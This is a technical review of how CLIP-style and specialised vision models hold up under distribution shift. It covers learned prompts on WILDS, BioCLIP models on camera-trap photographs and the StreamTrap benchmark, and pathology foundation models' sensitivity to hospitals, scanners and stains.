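Few papers test learned prompts on WILDS. The CoOp and CoCoOp papers measured robustness to new image sources on four ImageNet variants, where zero-shot CLIP is already strong. One exception is *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025), which trained CoOp on up to 16 images per class, using half the classes of iWildCam (excluding "empty") and half those of FMoW.

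| Method | iWildCam ID (%) | iWildCam OOD (%) | FMoW ID (%) | FMoW OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| CoOp | 40.8 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
| LoCoOp | 45.4 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 |

LoCoOp is a variant of CoOp that also trains the model not to match backgrounds to class names. CoOp gained 27 points on new cameras using fewer than 1,500 photographs, which is a large gain for so few trained parameters. Its accuracy was no lower on new cameras than on old ones. These figures are plain accuracies on half the classes, so they cannot be compared with the macro F1 scores of fine-tuned models.

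The test mainly measured whether a model can tell that an image shows a class missing from its list. On camera traps, CoOp did this worse than zero-shot CLIP. The chance that a photograph of a listed species got a higher confidence score than one of an unlisted class fell from 76% to 71%. On FMoW, the same measure rose from 53% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. An ecologist who expects unfamiliar species should test separately whether the model can detect them.

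Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested both learned prompts and full fine-tuning on DomainNet in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. With ViT-B/16, zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.1%, the prompt methods CoOp and CoCoOp averaged 58.8% and 59.4%, and ordinary full fine-tuning averaged only 44.4%. People expected training fewer parameters to have this advantage. CLIP's features are already good for this task, so changing them can reduce accuracy more than it can improve it.

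Chi and colleagues argue that frozen features alone are not enough for WILDS. Their method, L2C, keeps CLIP frozen but adds a second network that takes the image as input and supplies information that CLIP's features lack. Before classifying images from a new camera, region or hospital, L2C uses 16 unlabelled images from that source to adjust both the image and the text vectors. Unlike CoOp, it trains on the full WILDS training set.

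| Method | CLIP model | iWildCam macro F1 | FMoW worst region (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDPG | ViT-B/16 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 93.2 |
| L2C | ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 94.2 |
| VDPG | ViT-L/14 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 96.0 |
| L2C | ViT-L/14 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 96.1 |

VDPG, an earlier method, also uses unlabelled images from the new source but works only with CLIP's frozen features. The extra network helps most with the smaller CLIP model, whose features are weaker. Even so, L2C only matches FLYP with that model (35.6 and 41.3). With ViT-L/14, L2C scores 48.6 on new cameras, compared with 46.0 for FLYP with higher-resolution images and weight averaging, though L2C has the advantage of seeing images from each new camera.

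L2C is also much larger than a learned prompt. With ViT-B/16, it trains 13.8 million parameters for Camelyon17, 27.9 million for iWildCam and 49.2 million for FMoW. The FMoW figure is a third of the number trained in full fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues say that the added network has to be larger for tasks that are further from what CLIP learned in pretraining.

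## BioCLIP and BioCLIP 2 on camera-trap photographs

Prompts and adapters prepare CLIP for one task at a time. Another option, which takes more compute, is to continue its pretraining on millions of pictures of organisms so that one model can name species anywhere without further training. *BIOCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 10 million images, and *BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) did it with 214 million.

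### Training on taxonomic names

BioCLIP starts from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 weights and keeps CLIP's contrastive loss. It mainly changes the text, giving each image a taxonomic name that lists the seven ranks from kingdom to species. For the black-billed magpie, that is "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia". Users often have only a shorter name, so each training step uses a random choice from the full name, the scientific name ("Pica hudsonia"), the common name and combinations of these.

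An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each species, and its labels don't indicate that two magpies are related. BioCLIP's text encoder processes a taxonomic name from left to right, and the names of two magpies differ only in the last word. Even if the training data has no yellow-billed magpies (*Pica nuttalli*), training moves pictures of other magpies towards texts that begin with the same six words, so a photograph of the missing species should land near the right genus. That is enough to name the species if it is the only magpie on the user's list, but if the black-billed magpie is also listed, the model has little to distinguish them except an unfamiliar last word.

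Stevens and colleagues tested this on 400 species, from near threatened to extinct in the wild, that they had left out of the training data. BioCLIP correctly identifies the species in 37.1% of the images, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. But in Gu and colleagues' tests, a larger CLIP model without any biological training scores 35.2% on the same images, so the result is weak evidence that the hierarchy helps. In a more direct test, Gu and colleagues trained on scientific names alone, without the higher ranks, and accuracy at predicting the habitats and ecological roles of fish fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

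### From 10 million to 214 million images

BioCLIP's training set, TreeOfLife-10M, has 10.4 million images of about 454,000 taxa (species or broader groups). Volunteers on the website iNaturalist took 2.7 million of the images, 1.1 million are laboratory pictures of insects, and the rest come from the online Encyclopedia of Life. None of these sources specializes in camera-trap photographs.

TreeOfLife-200M has 214 million images of about 952,000 taxa. Most come from GBIF, an international database of species records, which supplied 151 million pictures from volunteers, 51.8 million of museum specimens and 617,800 from camera traps. The camera-trap images are only 0.3% of the total, but there are almost five times as many as in iWildCam's training set. Gu and colleagues used MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap images, to discard empty frames.

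BioCLIP 2 uses a larger image encoder than BioCLIP, ViT-L/14, and its training data includes 26 million ordinary web images with captions so that the model would keep its general abilities.

### Scores on five camera-trap datasets

Gu and colleagues tested the models on images from five camera-trap collections, with equal numbers of images per class and roughly 20 to 40 classes in each. They removed copies of test images from the training data, a step that a later section examines. For the few-shot tests, they averaged the image vectors of one or five labelled examples per class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. The table gives mean accuracy over the five collections.

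| Model | Pretraining data | Zero-shot (%) | One example (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Web images with text | 29.5 | 36.0 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP | Web images with text | 33.7 | 37.8 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2 | General images without text | – | 47.7 | 66.8 |
| BioTrove-CLIP | iNaturalist photographs | 10.7 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| BioCLIP | TreeOfLife-10M | 31.7 | 35.0 | 54.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | TreeOfLife-200M | 53.9 | 48.1 | 67.7 |

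BioCLIP scored only slightly higher than CLIP zero-shot, and lower than SigLIP, a general model similar to CLIP. Its image encoder is smaller than theirs, which puts it at a disadvantage. One collection, from islands, also lowers its average considerably. BioCLIP scored 18.4% there, and CLIP scored 27.1%. This is the only collection for which Gu and colleagues used common names instead of scientific ones. On the other four, BioCLIP averages 35.0%, about the same as SigLIP (35.1%) and 5 percentage points more than CLIP.

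Even so, BioCLIP's extra training on species helped much less on camera traps than on other species tests. Across all ten of Gu and colleagues' species tests, which include birds, insects, fungi and leaves, BioCLIP leads CLIP by 12 points.

Poor picture quality is a likely reason that BioCLIP does worse on camera-trap photographs. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) gave BioCLIP a list of 96 species and pictures cropped to the animal. It correctly named the species in 89.0% of clear iNaturalist photographs but only 71.0% of camera-trap pictures. It also beat four small multimodal language models on both sets. Across the models they tested, accuracy dropped at the level of genus and family as well as species. Confusion between close relatives would have little effect on accuracy at those broader levels, so the animals were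 probably hard to see. The 18-point gap may be somewhat too large, because BioCLIP's training data could include some of the clear photographs.

### Did the camera-trap images make the difference?

BioCLIP 2 was 22 points more accurate than BioCLIP on camera-trap photographs. Gu and colleagues credit the wider range of species and image types in the new training data, but they also changed the encoder size and the training procedure. The new data included 617,800 camera-trap images, but accuracy rose even more on fungi (by 43 points) and on the 400 rare species (by 40), and those images are unlikely to explain these larger gains. Measuring how much they contributed would require training the same model without them.

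Photographs of species can be the wrong kind of specialized training data for camera traps. BioTrove-CLIP, trained only on iNaturalist pictures, does much worse than CLIP on camera traps, even with five labelled examples. Its smaller encoder may explain part of the gap, but BioCLIP has an encoder of the same size and scores three times as high as BioTrove-CLIP zero-shot.

DINOv2's results suggest that BioCLIP 2's main advantage on camera traps is that it connects images with names. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, so it cannot classify by name. With five examples per class, it comes within a point of BioCLIP 2 and is slightly ahead on two of the five collections. The standard deviations are mostly 1 to 3 points per collection, so the two are practically tied. An ecologist with five labelled photographs of every species would gain little from BioCLIP 2's biological pretraining.

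BioCLIP 2 classifies camera-trap photographs more accurately from species names alone (53.9%) than from one labelled photograph per species (48.1%), but less accurately than from five.

BioCLIP 2 and DINOv2 perform almost equally on camera-trap photographs, but not on tasks with many similar species. With five examples per class on one insect test, BioCLIP 2 reached 89.3% accuracy and DINOv2 reached 14.7%. The camera-trap collections have a few dozen classes, many of them large animals that look quite different from each other. Recognizing a dim or partly hidden animal may therefore matter more in these collections than telling similar species apart.

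Vyskočil and Picek (2024) also found, in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, that DINOv2's features work well on camera-trap photographs. They gave each photograph the label of similar training images, without training a classifier. Accuracy was only 1.0% below that of their best supervised approach on photographs from the American Southwest and 4.7% below on photographs from Central Europe.

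### Newer versions

BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, released in 2026, uses a still larger encoder (ViT-H/14) and 233 million images. Its gain on camera-trap photographs is modest for a much bigger network. Gu, Stevens and colleagues report in *Model Card for BioCLIP 2.5 Huge* a zero-shot accuracy of 58.7% on the five camera-trap collections, 4.8 points above BioCLIP 2.

*BioCAP* (2025) keeps BioCLIP's 10 million images and small encoder but adds machine-written captions that describe visible traits. According to Imageomics' *Vision Foundation Models for the Tree of Life*, the captions raise average classification accuracy by 8.8 points over BioCLIP. That average covers plants, fungi and insects as well as camera traps.

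### StreamTrap: 546 cameras followed over time

WILDS tests how well a model works at new cameras. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, argue that ecologists more often need a model that keeps working at the same camera. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 cameras from 17 collections, each with more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months.

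Each camera's pictures are split into periods of 30 days or more. A model can train on the labelled pictures from all periods so far and is then tested on the next period. The test data is therefore out of distribution in time, even though the camera has not moved. The score is accuracy averaged over species within each period, then averaged over the periods.

The test conditions are fairly easy. Jeon and colleagues crop each picture around the animal and keep only pictures in which MegaDetector detects an animal with more than 80% confidence, so there are no empty frames. The model chooses only among species known to occur at the site, and the main results exclude species with fewer than ten images in a period.

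Under these conditions, BioCLIP 2 averages 84.3% without training on the site, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. BioCLIP 2 scored 53.9% on Gu and colleagues' test, but the setting here is easier, so the higher score is not evidence of progress. CLIP trails by 12 points, half as much as on that test, possibly because StreamTrap uses common names, which appear in web captions much more often than Latin ones.

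Scores vary widely between sites. BioCLIP 2 exceeds 90% at 161 of the 546 sites but scores between 50% and 80% at 162 others. An ecologist could probably use it as it is at the first group of sites, but at the second, the natural next step is to fine-tune it on labelled pictures from the site.

### Fine-tuning on a site's own past

Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 sites chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracies. The second and third rows of the table split these sites by BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy.

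| Sites | Zero-shot (%) | Full fine-tuning on the past (%) | LoRA and balanced loss on the past (%) | LoRA and balanced loss on all periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 75.8 | 53.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 |
| Ten with the best zero-shot scores | 85.9 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Ten with the worst zero-shot scores | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.5 | 89.2 |

Ordinary full fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 sites, and at one, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Training small low-rank matrices (LoRA) with a loss that corrects for unequal species counts worked much better. The whole gain came from the ten sites where the zero-shot model was weak. At the other ten, average accuracy did not change, and accuracy fell at four.

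The models in the last column also trained on pictures from the periods they were tested on, though not on the test pictures themselves, which no real user could do in advance. The 8-point gap reflects the effect of not having labelled pictures from the future, but part of it comes from having fewer training pictures in the early periods.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails

One cause is that each camera photographs some species far more often than others. On average, the two most common species account for 71% of a camera's pictures, or about 4,500 images, while the two rarest have about 49 between them. A model can lower its training loss by favouring the common species, but the StreamTrap score gives every species equal weight.

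The loss that Jeon and colleagues recommend, balanced softmax, counters this directly. If $\eta_c$ is the model's score for species $c$ and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species, the loss for an image of species $y$ is

$$L=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{\eta_c}}$$

Suppose a site has 900 training pictures of deer and nine of bobcats, and the model gives both species the same score for a bobcat picture. The ordinary loss would set the probability of "bobcat" at 50%, but the balanced loss sets it at 9/909, or about 1%, so training keeps raising the bobcat score. That score has to exceed the deer score by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, for the probability to reach 50%. At test time the model uses the scores without the counts, which removes its bias towards deer.

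Combining LoRA with the changed loss worked much better than using either alone. In a comparison on 20 sites with all periods available for training, full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss scored 85.9%. Changing only the loss gave 85.1%, using only LoRA gave 86.0%, and combining the two gave 90.3%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps training stable when there are few examples, while the loss handles the imbalance. Learned prompts inside the image encoder also train few parameters, but they scored only 76.6%.

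The other cause is change over time. Vegetation, light and weather alter the background, and animals come and go with the seasons. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in species between two consecutive periods by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share of the pictures. If a site goes from 80% deer and 20% foxes to 30% deer and 70% foxes, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The highest possible total is 2, when the two periods have no species in common. They then average these totals over all pairs of consecutive periods at a site.

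Because the score weights species equally, a change in their proportions alone lowers it only slightly. It drops more when the new pictures include a species that was absent or nearly absent from the training pictures. Fine-tuning then lowers that species' score, even though BioCLIP 2 may have recognized the species well before fine-tuning.

Even with training pictures from all periods, ordinary full fine-tuning did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 sites, so change over time is only part of the explanation. The recommended recipe reduced that number to 72, and at most of these the loss was 5 points or less. Blurred and badly exposed pictures seem to explain most of the larger losses. At the six worst sites, the training and test pictures differed sharply. For instance, most training pictures were taken during the day and most test pictures at night.

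### Weight interpolation with hindsight

Jeon and colleagues also averaged the fine-tuned weights with BioCLIP 2's original weights, as in WiSE-FT, and tried two other corrections. One adds a constant to the scores of species that were rare or missing in training. The other goes back to whichever earlier version of the model works best on the next period. They tested all three on 50 more sites.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
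|---|---|
| LoRA and balanced loss on the past | 79.8 |
| With averaged weights | 83.2 |
| With raised scores for rare and missing species | 83.7 |
| With the best earlier version | 86.1 |
| With the best of the three for each site | 86.7 |
| LoRA and balanced loss on all periods | 87.0 |

These gains are upper limits. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the future test pictures. Picking the best of many settings makes some random variation look like improvement, especially for species with few test pictures.

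Averaging could well help in practice, since BioCLIP 2 is a much stronger starting model on camera traps than the CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues used. A fairer test would use a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 at every site, or an $\alpha$ chosen on the latest past period.

### Unknown and rare species

BioCLIP 2 depends heavily on being given a list of the species that live at a site. At ten randomly chosen sites, Jeon and colleagues replaced this local list with all 1,096 classes in StreamTrap. In a separate test, they kept the local list but added to the test set the species with fewer than ten images in a period.

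| Model | Local list (%) | All 1,096 classes (%) | Local list, with rare species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot BioCLIP 2 | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| LoRA and balanced loss on the past | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| LoRA and balanced loss on all periods | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

Removing the local species list lowers zero-shot accuracy by 45 points, but it lowers the accuracy of the model trained on the site's past photographs by 7. When the list is available, that training adds 1.2 points, compared with 6.4 at the 20 sites described earlier, where BioCLIP 2 started out weaker. For many cameras, a good local species list may therefore improve accuracy more than fine-tuning does.

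The list of candidate names has to be specific to help. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) had BioCLIP 2 choose among about 900,000 names. The model got the phylum right for 92.5% of images but the species for only 54.5%. Limiting the names to the correct kingdom changed species accuracy by at most half a percentage point, presumably because most mistakes confuse more closely related species.

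In the last column of the table, which takes rare species into account, the model trained on all periods scores below the model without this training. For conservation work, the version with the best ordinary score can therefore be the worst choice for finding an endangered animal.

### Can a user tell in advance?

Ecologists would like to know whether BioCLIP 2 is accurate enough for a new site before they label any photographs from it. Jeon and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer, predicts its accuracy. Sites with higher average confidence tended to have higher accuracy, but there were many exceptions. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a species looks like one that is more common in its training data.

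Labelling a small random sample is a more direct check. With 100 independent pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a site at 90% from one at 60%. But such a sample contains few rare animals and covers only the season when the camera took the pictures.

Knowing when to update a deployed model is just as hard. Jeon and colleagues collected equal numbers of cases in which training on the latest period helped and in which it hurt. Updating raised accuracy on the next period from 64.6% to 89.6% in the cases where it helped, and lowered it from 86.2% to 65.3% in the others. A wrong decision therefore lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, yet rules based on confidence or on how unusual the new pictures looked were right only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

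### Supervised tools such as SpeciesNet

Ecologists can also use classifiers already trained on labelled camera-trap pictures. SpeciesNet is trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. It classifies animals that MegaDetector has detected, uses the location to rule out species, and gives a broader label, such as the family, when its confidence is low. DeepFaune is a similar tool for European animals. It was built on DINOv2, and its latest version uses DINOv3.

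None of the work described here tests BioCLIP 2 and SpeciesNet on the same images, so it is unclear which is more accurate. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) considers supervised tools more reliable, partly because of the StreamTrap results, but did not include BioCLIP in the tests.

Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune on 28 British classes and compared it with the original tools on 20,212 pictures from a British volunteer project. The fine-tuned model scored 88.8%, SpeciesNet 59.0% and the original DeepFaune 56.5%. Much of that gap comes from the labels. The original DeepFaune reports any squirrel as "squirrel", which counts as wrong when the task is to separate native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. When Fergus scored both versions of DeepFaune on the coarser labels, the original scored slightly higher, at 91.4% against 88.8%. Models like BioCLIP 2 avoid this problem because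 the user supplies the class names, but they still have to tell the two squirrels apart.

Fine-tuning worked well in Fergus's tests, even with little data. Training on a tenth of the set, about 150 pictures per class, gave almost the same accuracy on the volunteers' pictures as training on all of it. These results probably differ from StreamTrap's because the pictures come from different sources. A regional archive can supply a reasonable number of examples of each species, whereas a single camera may record thousands of deer and only a handful of anything else.

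## BiomedCLIP and pathology models on tissue from new hospitals

BiomedCLIP is one of the specialized versions of CLIP for medicine. Microsoft researchers trained it much as OpenAI trained CLIP, but on 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million scientific articles (*BiomedCLIP*, 2023). The figures include microscope images of tissue and many other kinds of biomedical image.

Pathology models specialize further. A scanned tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so developers cut it into small tiles and train on those. PLIP was trained on about 210,000 pathology images with text from Twitter. CONCH was trained first on 16 million tiles without text, then on more than 1.1 million images with captions from medical papers. UNI and Virchow2 were trained without text, UNI on 100 million tiles from over 100,000 slides and Virchow2 on 3.1 million slides.

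UNI and Virchow2 both use versions of the training method behind DINOv2. Two networks, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same tile, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The features therefore come to describe what the crops have in common, which includes the stain and the scanner as well as the tissue, because both crops come from the same slide. Developers randomly change the colours of the crops to counter this.

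Like DINOv2, UNI and Virchow2 have no text encoder, so someone has to train a classifier on their features.

### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Zero-shot CLIP does little better than guessing on tumour tissue, but its features may still be useful. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained linear probes on the frozen features of CLIP and seven pathology models. For Camelyon17, Koyun took 20,000 patches from each of the five hospitals, then trained the probes on one hospital's patches and tested them on another's, which gives 20 train-test pairs.

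Most of the results are AUROCs. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | PatchCamelyon, macro F1 (%) | PatchCamelyon with 1% of labels, AUROC | Camelyon17, other hospitals, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1 | 0.881 | 0.849 |
| PLIP | 87.2 | 0.942 | 0.966 |
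| CONCH | 89.8 | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| UNI | 93.5 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| Virchow2 | 93.7 | 0.979 | 0.995 |

The last column averages over training sets of 140 to 14,000 patches. With the largest, CLIP reaches 0.885 and Virchow2 0.996.

On PatchCamelyon, CLIP's probe does no better than the one Radford and colleagues trained on an ImageNet ResNet, which scored 83.3%. Pathology pretraining helps a great deal. UNI reaches an AUROC of 0.982 with 2,620 labelled patches, while CLIP reaches 0.917 with all 262,144. Koyun's colour preprocessing of the PatchCamelyon images did not suit CLIP and PLIP, but both also come last on Camelyon17, where every model got the preprocessing its developers recommend.

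AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can reach 0.995 at a new hospital and still be affected by the change of hospital. Suppose a classifier gives tumour patches a probability of 0.8 and normal patches 0.4, and a paler stain at the new hospital lowers these to 0.45 and 0.1. The AUROC is still 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels every patch normal, and its accuracy is 50%. AUROC scores therefore cannot be compared with the 70.3% accuracy of the ordinary WILDS network.

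Models without specialized pretraining can also do well on Camelyon17. L2C, which adapts general CLIP to each new hospital, reached 96.1% accuracy on the official test set.

### BiomedCLIP on blood cells

Koyun did not test BiomedCLIP, but Sharma and Tapadiva included it when they compared frozen encoders on white blood cells. The table compares scores on the training collection with scores on the three collections from other equipment.

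| Encoder | Macro F1, same collection | Macro F1, average of three new collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.981 | 0.370 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.980 | 0.405 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.986 | 0.472 |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.542 |
| RedDino, trained on blood cells | 0.994 | 0.566 |

BiomedCLIP is slightly ahead of the smaller CLIP model on the new collections but well behind an ordinary ImageNet network. Two encoders pretrained on tissue, Lunit-DINO and Phikon, average 0.435 and 0.374. Medical pretraining in general therefore did not protect against a change of equipment. However, blood smears look different from tissue sections, so these results are weak evidence of how BiomedCLIP would do on Camelyon17.

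### How much do the features depend on the hospital?

Laboratories usually colour tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The colours vary with the thickness of the section, how the laboratory preserved it and which batch of chemicals it used. Scanners add further differences in colour, sharpness and compression.

A linear probe trained to predict the hospital from a model's features can show whether those features contain information about where an image came from. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), by researchers at the Berlin institute BIFOLD and several partners, tested 20 pathology models this way. The probes identified the correct hospital for 88–98% of the images.

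That result shows that the information is there, but not how much it matters beside the tissue itself. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) therefore introduced a robustness index, which looks at the images whose features are most similar to those of a given patch. The later study made it part of a benchmark, PathoROB, with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. In this version,

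$$R=\frac{n_{\text{tissue}}}{n_{\text{tissue}}+n_{\text{hospital}}}$$

where $n_{\text{tissue}}$ counts neighbours with the same tissue class from a different hospital, and $n_{\text{hospital}}$ counts neighbours with a different class from the same hospital. Neighbours that match in both respects, or in neither, do not count. If five of a patch's ten neighbours match in both, one shares only the tissue class and four share only the hospital, $R$ is 1/5, or 0.2.

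In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) list the index for several models, including their own. The last column of the table repeats Koyun's Camelyon17 scores.

| Model | Slides used in pretraining | Index, Camelyon images | Index, average of three datasets | AUROC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.469 | – |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.598 | 0.994 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.630 | 0.992 |
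| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.892 | – |

UNI's features group the Camelyon images mostly by hospital, yet a probe on them ranks patches from new hospitals almost perfectly. An example with only two features per patch shows how both can be true. Suppose the first feature is 0 at hospital A and 10 at hospital B, and the second is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour. A tumour patch from A is 1 away from A's normal patches and 10 away from B's tumour patches, so the index is close to 0. But a classifier that uses only the second feature is right at both hospitals. A probe trained at A alone will learn that classifier, because the first feature never varies there.

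When a training set pools several hospitals and most of the tumours come from one of them, the feature that identifies the hospital predicts the label quite well, and the probe can learn to rely on it. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Each of Koyun's training sets came from a single hospital and was half tumour, so the hospital could not predict the label.

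More pretraining data seems to improve robustness, but it is not the only factor. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the study of 20 models. HERO has the highest index in the table, though it was trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. Li and colleagues sampled their tiles so that common tissue patterns did not crowd out rare ones, but they also changed other parts of the training, so the reason for HERO's lead is unclear.

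### The same slides on five scanners

Hospitals differ in both patients and equipment, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the equipment. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. They tested 13 pathology models and a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

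In one test, each scan from one device was matched to the most similar scan from another device, ideally of the same slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5, the successor to CONCH, found the right slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Between two scanners of the same make and model, every encoder almost always found the right slide.

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on slides from a public American archive to predict tumour grade and three standard biomarkers. On the Swedish slides, AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, though tumour grading was consistently worse on one of them. The predicted probabilities varied much more. For most pairs of scanners, the same slide got systematically higher probabilities on one than on the other, a shift that AUROC cannot detect.

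The final diagnosis for a patient could therefore depend on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues measured how often the five predictions agreed using Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one biomarker to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another.

CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent models overall, though not the best at ranking patients. Thiringer and colleagues think this is because the models' captioned training images come from varied sources. CONCHv1.5 supports this explanation because it started from the weights of UNI, whose features were among those that changed most between scanners. Training with captions therefore probably removed much of the scanner's influence.

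Features that change little between scanners can still be poor. By one measure, the ResNet's features changed least between scanners, but only because the model gave nearly every slide similar features. It was among the worst at finding the same slide again.

Differences between hospitals' scanners matter less than differences between their stains. Li and colleagues report a test on tissue that researchers had either rescanned or restained. Virchow2 ranked the matching image among the ten most similar in 61% of cases after a change of scanner, but in only 31% after a change of stain. A test that keeps the stain fixed will therefore underestimate the difference between two hospitals.

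### Do hospital-bound features lead to worse diagnoses?

Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, measured how cleanly the features of eight models separate slides by hospital. They used 621 slides of six types of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. For each model, they averaged the features within each slide, reduced the averages to two dimensions and scored the separation. A score near 0 means the two hospitals overlap, and a score near 1 means they form separate clusters.

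PLIP scored 0.686 and KEEP scored 0.028, though both are image-text models. CONCH also scored low. Training with text is evidently not enough to remove the hospital effect, and the quality or variety of the images may matter more.

PLIP was also the least accurate model, at 67.5% averaged over the six tumour types. Virchow2 was the most accurate at 86.8%, although the features of three other models separated the hospitals less than its features did. Both accuracies come from a classifier that learns which parts of a slide to attend to. A simpler classifier, which assigns each slide to the tumour type with the most similar average features, was 11.9 points less accurate on average and was affected more by features tied to the hospital.

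The evidence for a link between separation by hospital and accuracy is weak. Separation accounts for 43% of the variation in accuracy with the simple classifier and 35% with the other. With only eight models, a figure as high as 43% would occur by chance about one time in twelve, and PLIP may account for much of it. Meseguer and colleagues also did not hold out either hospital for testing, so their accuracies are in-distribution scores. Hospital-specific features may therefore lower accuracy even at hospitals seen in training, but these scores do not measure how much accuracy would drop at a new one.

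### When the task changes too

PRISM also contains much worse results. Koyun trained probes on one public dataset and tested them on another, and they often scored close to chance. The table gives the range of scores across the eight models when the probes were trained with all the training labels.

| Training task | Test task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes (PatchCamelyon) | Type of colon polyp (MHIST) | 0.442–0.645 |
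| Type of colon polyp (MHIST) | Tumour in lymph nodes (PatchCamelyon) | 0.430–0.696 |
| Tumour in colorectal tissue (CRC) | Carcinoma in breast tissue (BRACS) | 0.428–0.661 |
| Carcinoma in breast tissue (BRACS) | Tumour in colorectal tissue (CRC) | 0.240–0.746 |
| Tumour in lymph nodes, one hospital (Camelyon17) | The same, another hospital | 0.885–0.996 |

The first two rows barely test robustness. The MHIST task is to classify a polyp as hyperplastic or as a sessile serrated adenoma, and neither is a tumour in a lymph node. Even a perfect tumour detector wouldn't necessarily rank one type above the other, so it could easily score near 0.5.

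The breast and colorectal tasks are more similar, since both involve detecting cancer, but their non-cancer classes differ. In the colorectal set, these are other kinds of tissue, such as muscle and fat, while in the breast set they include benign and precancerous growths, which resemble cancer much more. CONCH's score of 0.240 from breast to colorectal tissue means it usually ranked the two classes in the wrong order.

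Changing only the hospital, as in the Camelyon17 test, caused little of the drop in performance. A perfect AUROC is 1, so the average loss on that test was at most 0.115 for CLIP and 0.004 for Virchow2. Virchow2 averaged 0.66 on the other four tests, 0.34 below a perfect score. Nearly all of that gap must come from the new organ or the new definition of the classes. The experiment cannot separate these two effects because no test changed the organ and kept the definition.

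Koyun also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. When a classifier did not transfer, training it on more labels tended to increase this error. A probe on Prov-GigaPath, trained on polyps and tested on lymph nodes, had an error of 0.24 with 1% of the labels and 0.46 with all of them. The probe became more confident, but its AUROC stayed near 0.5. In transfers between Camelyon17 hospitals, more labels increased the error in only 10 of 160 cases, eight of them with CLIP.

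Koyun suggests treating a rising calibration error as a warning that a classifier does not transfer. But a hospital would need its own labelled images to calculate this error, and it could use those images to measure accuracy directly.

### Correcting for stain and scanner

The best-known remedy is stain normalization, which recolours every image to match a reference. Batch correction instead adjusts the feature vectors so that those from different hospitals have similar averages and spread. According to BIFOLD, such corrections substantially reduced hospital-driven errors in the 20 models without retraining them. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even using both did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

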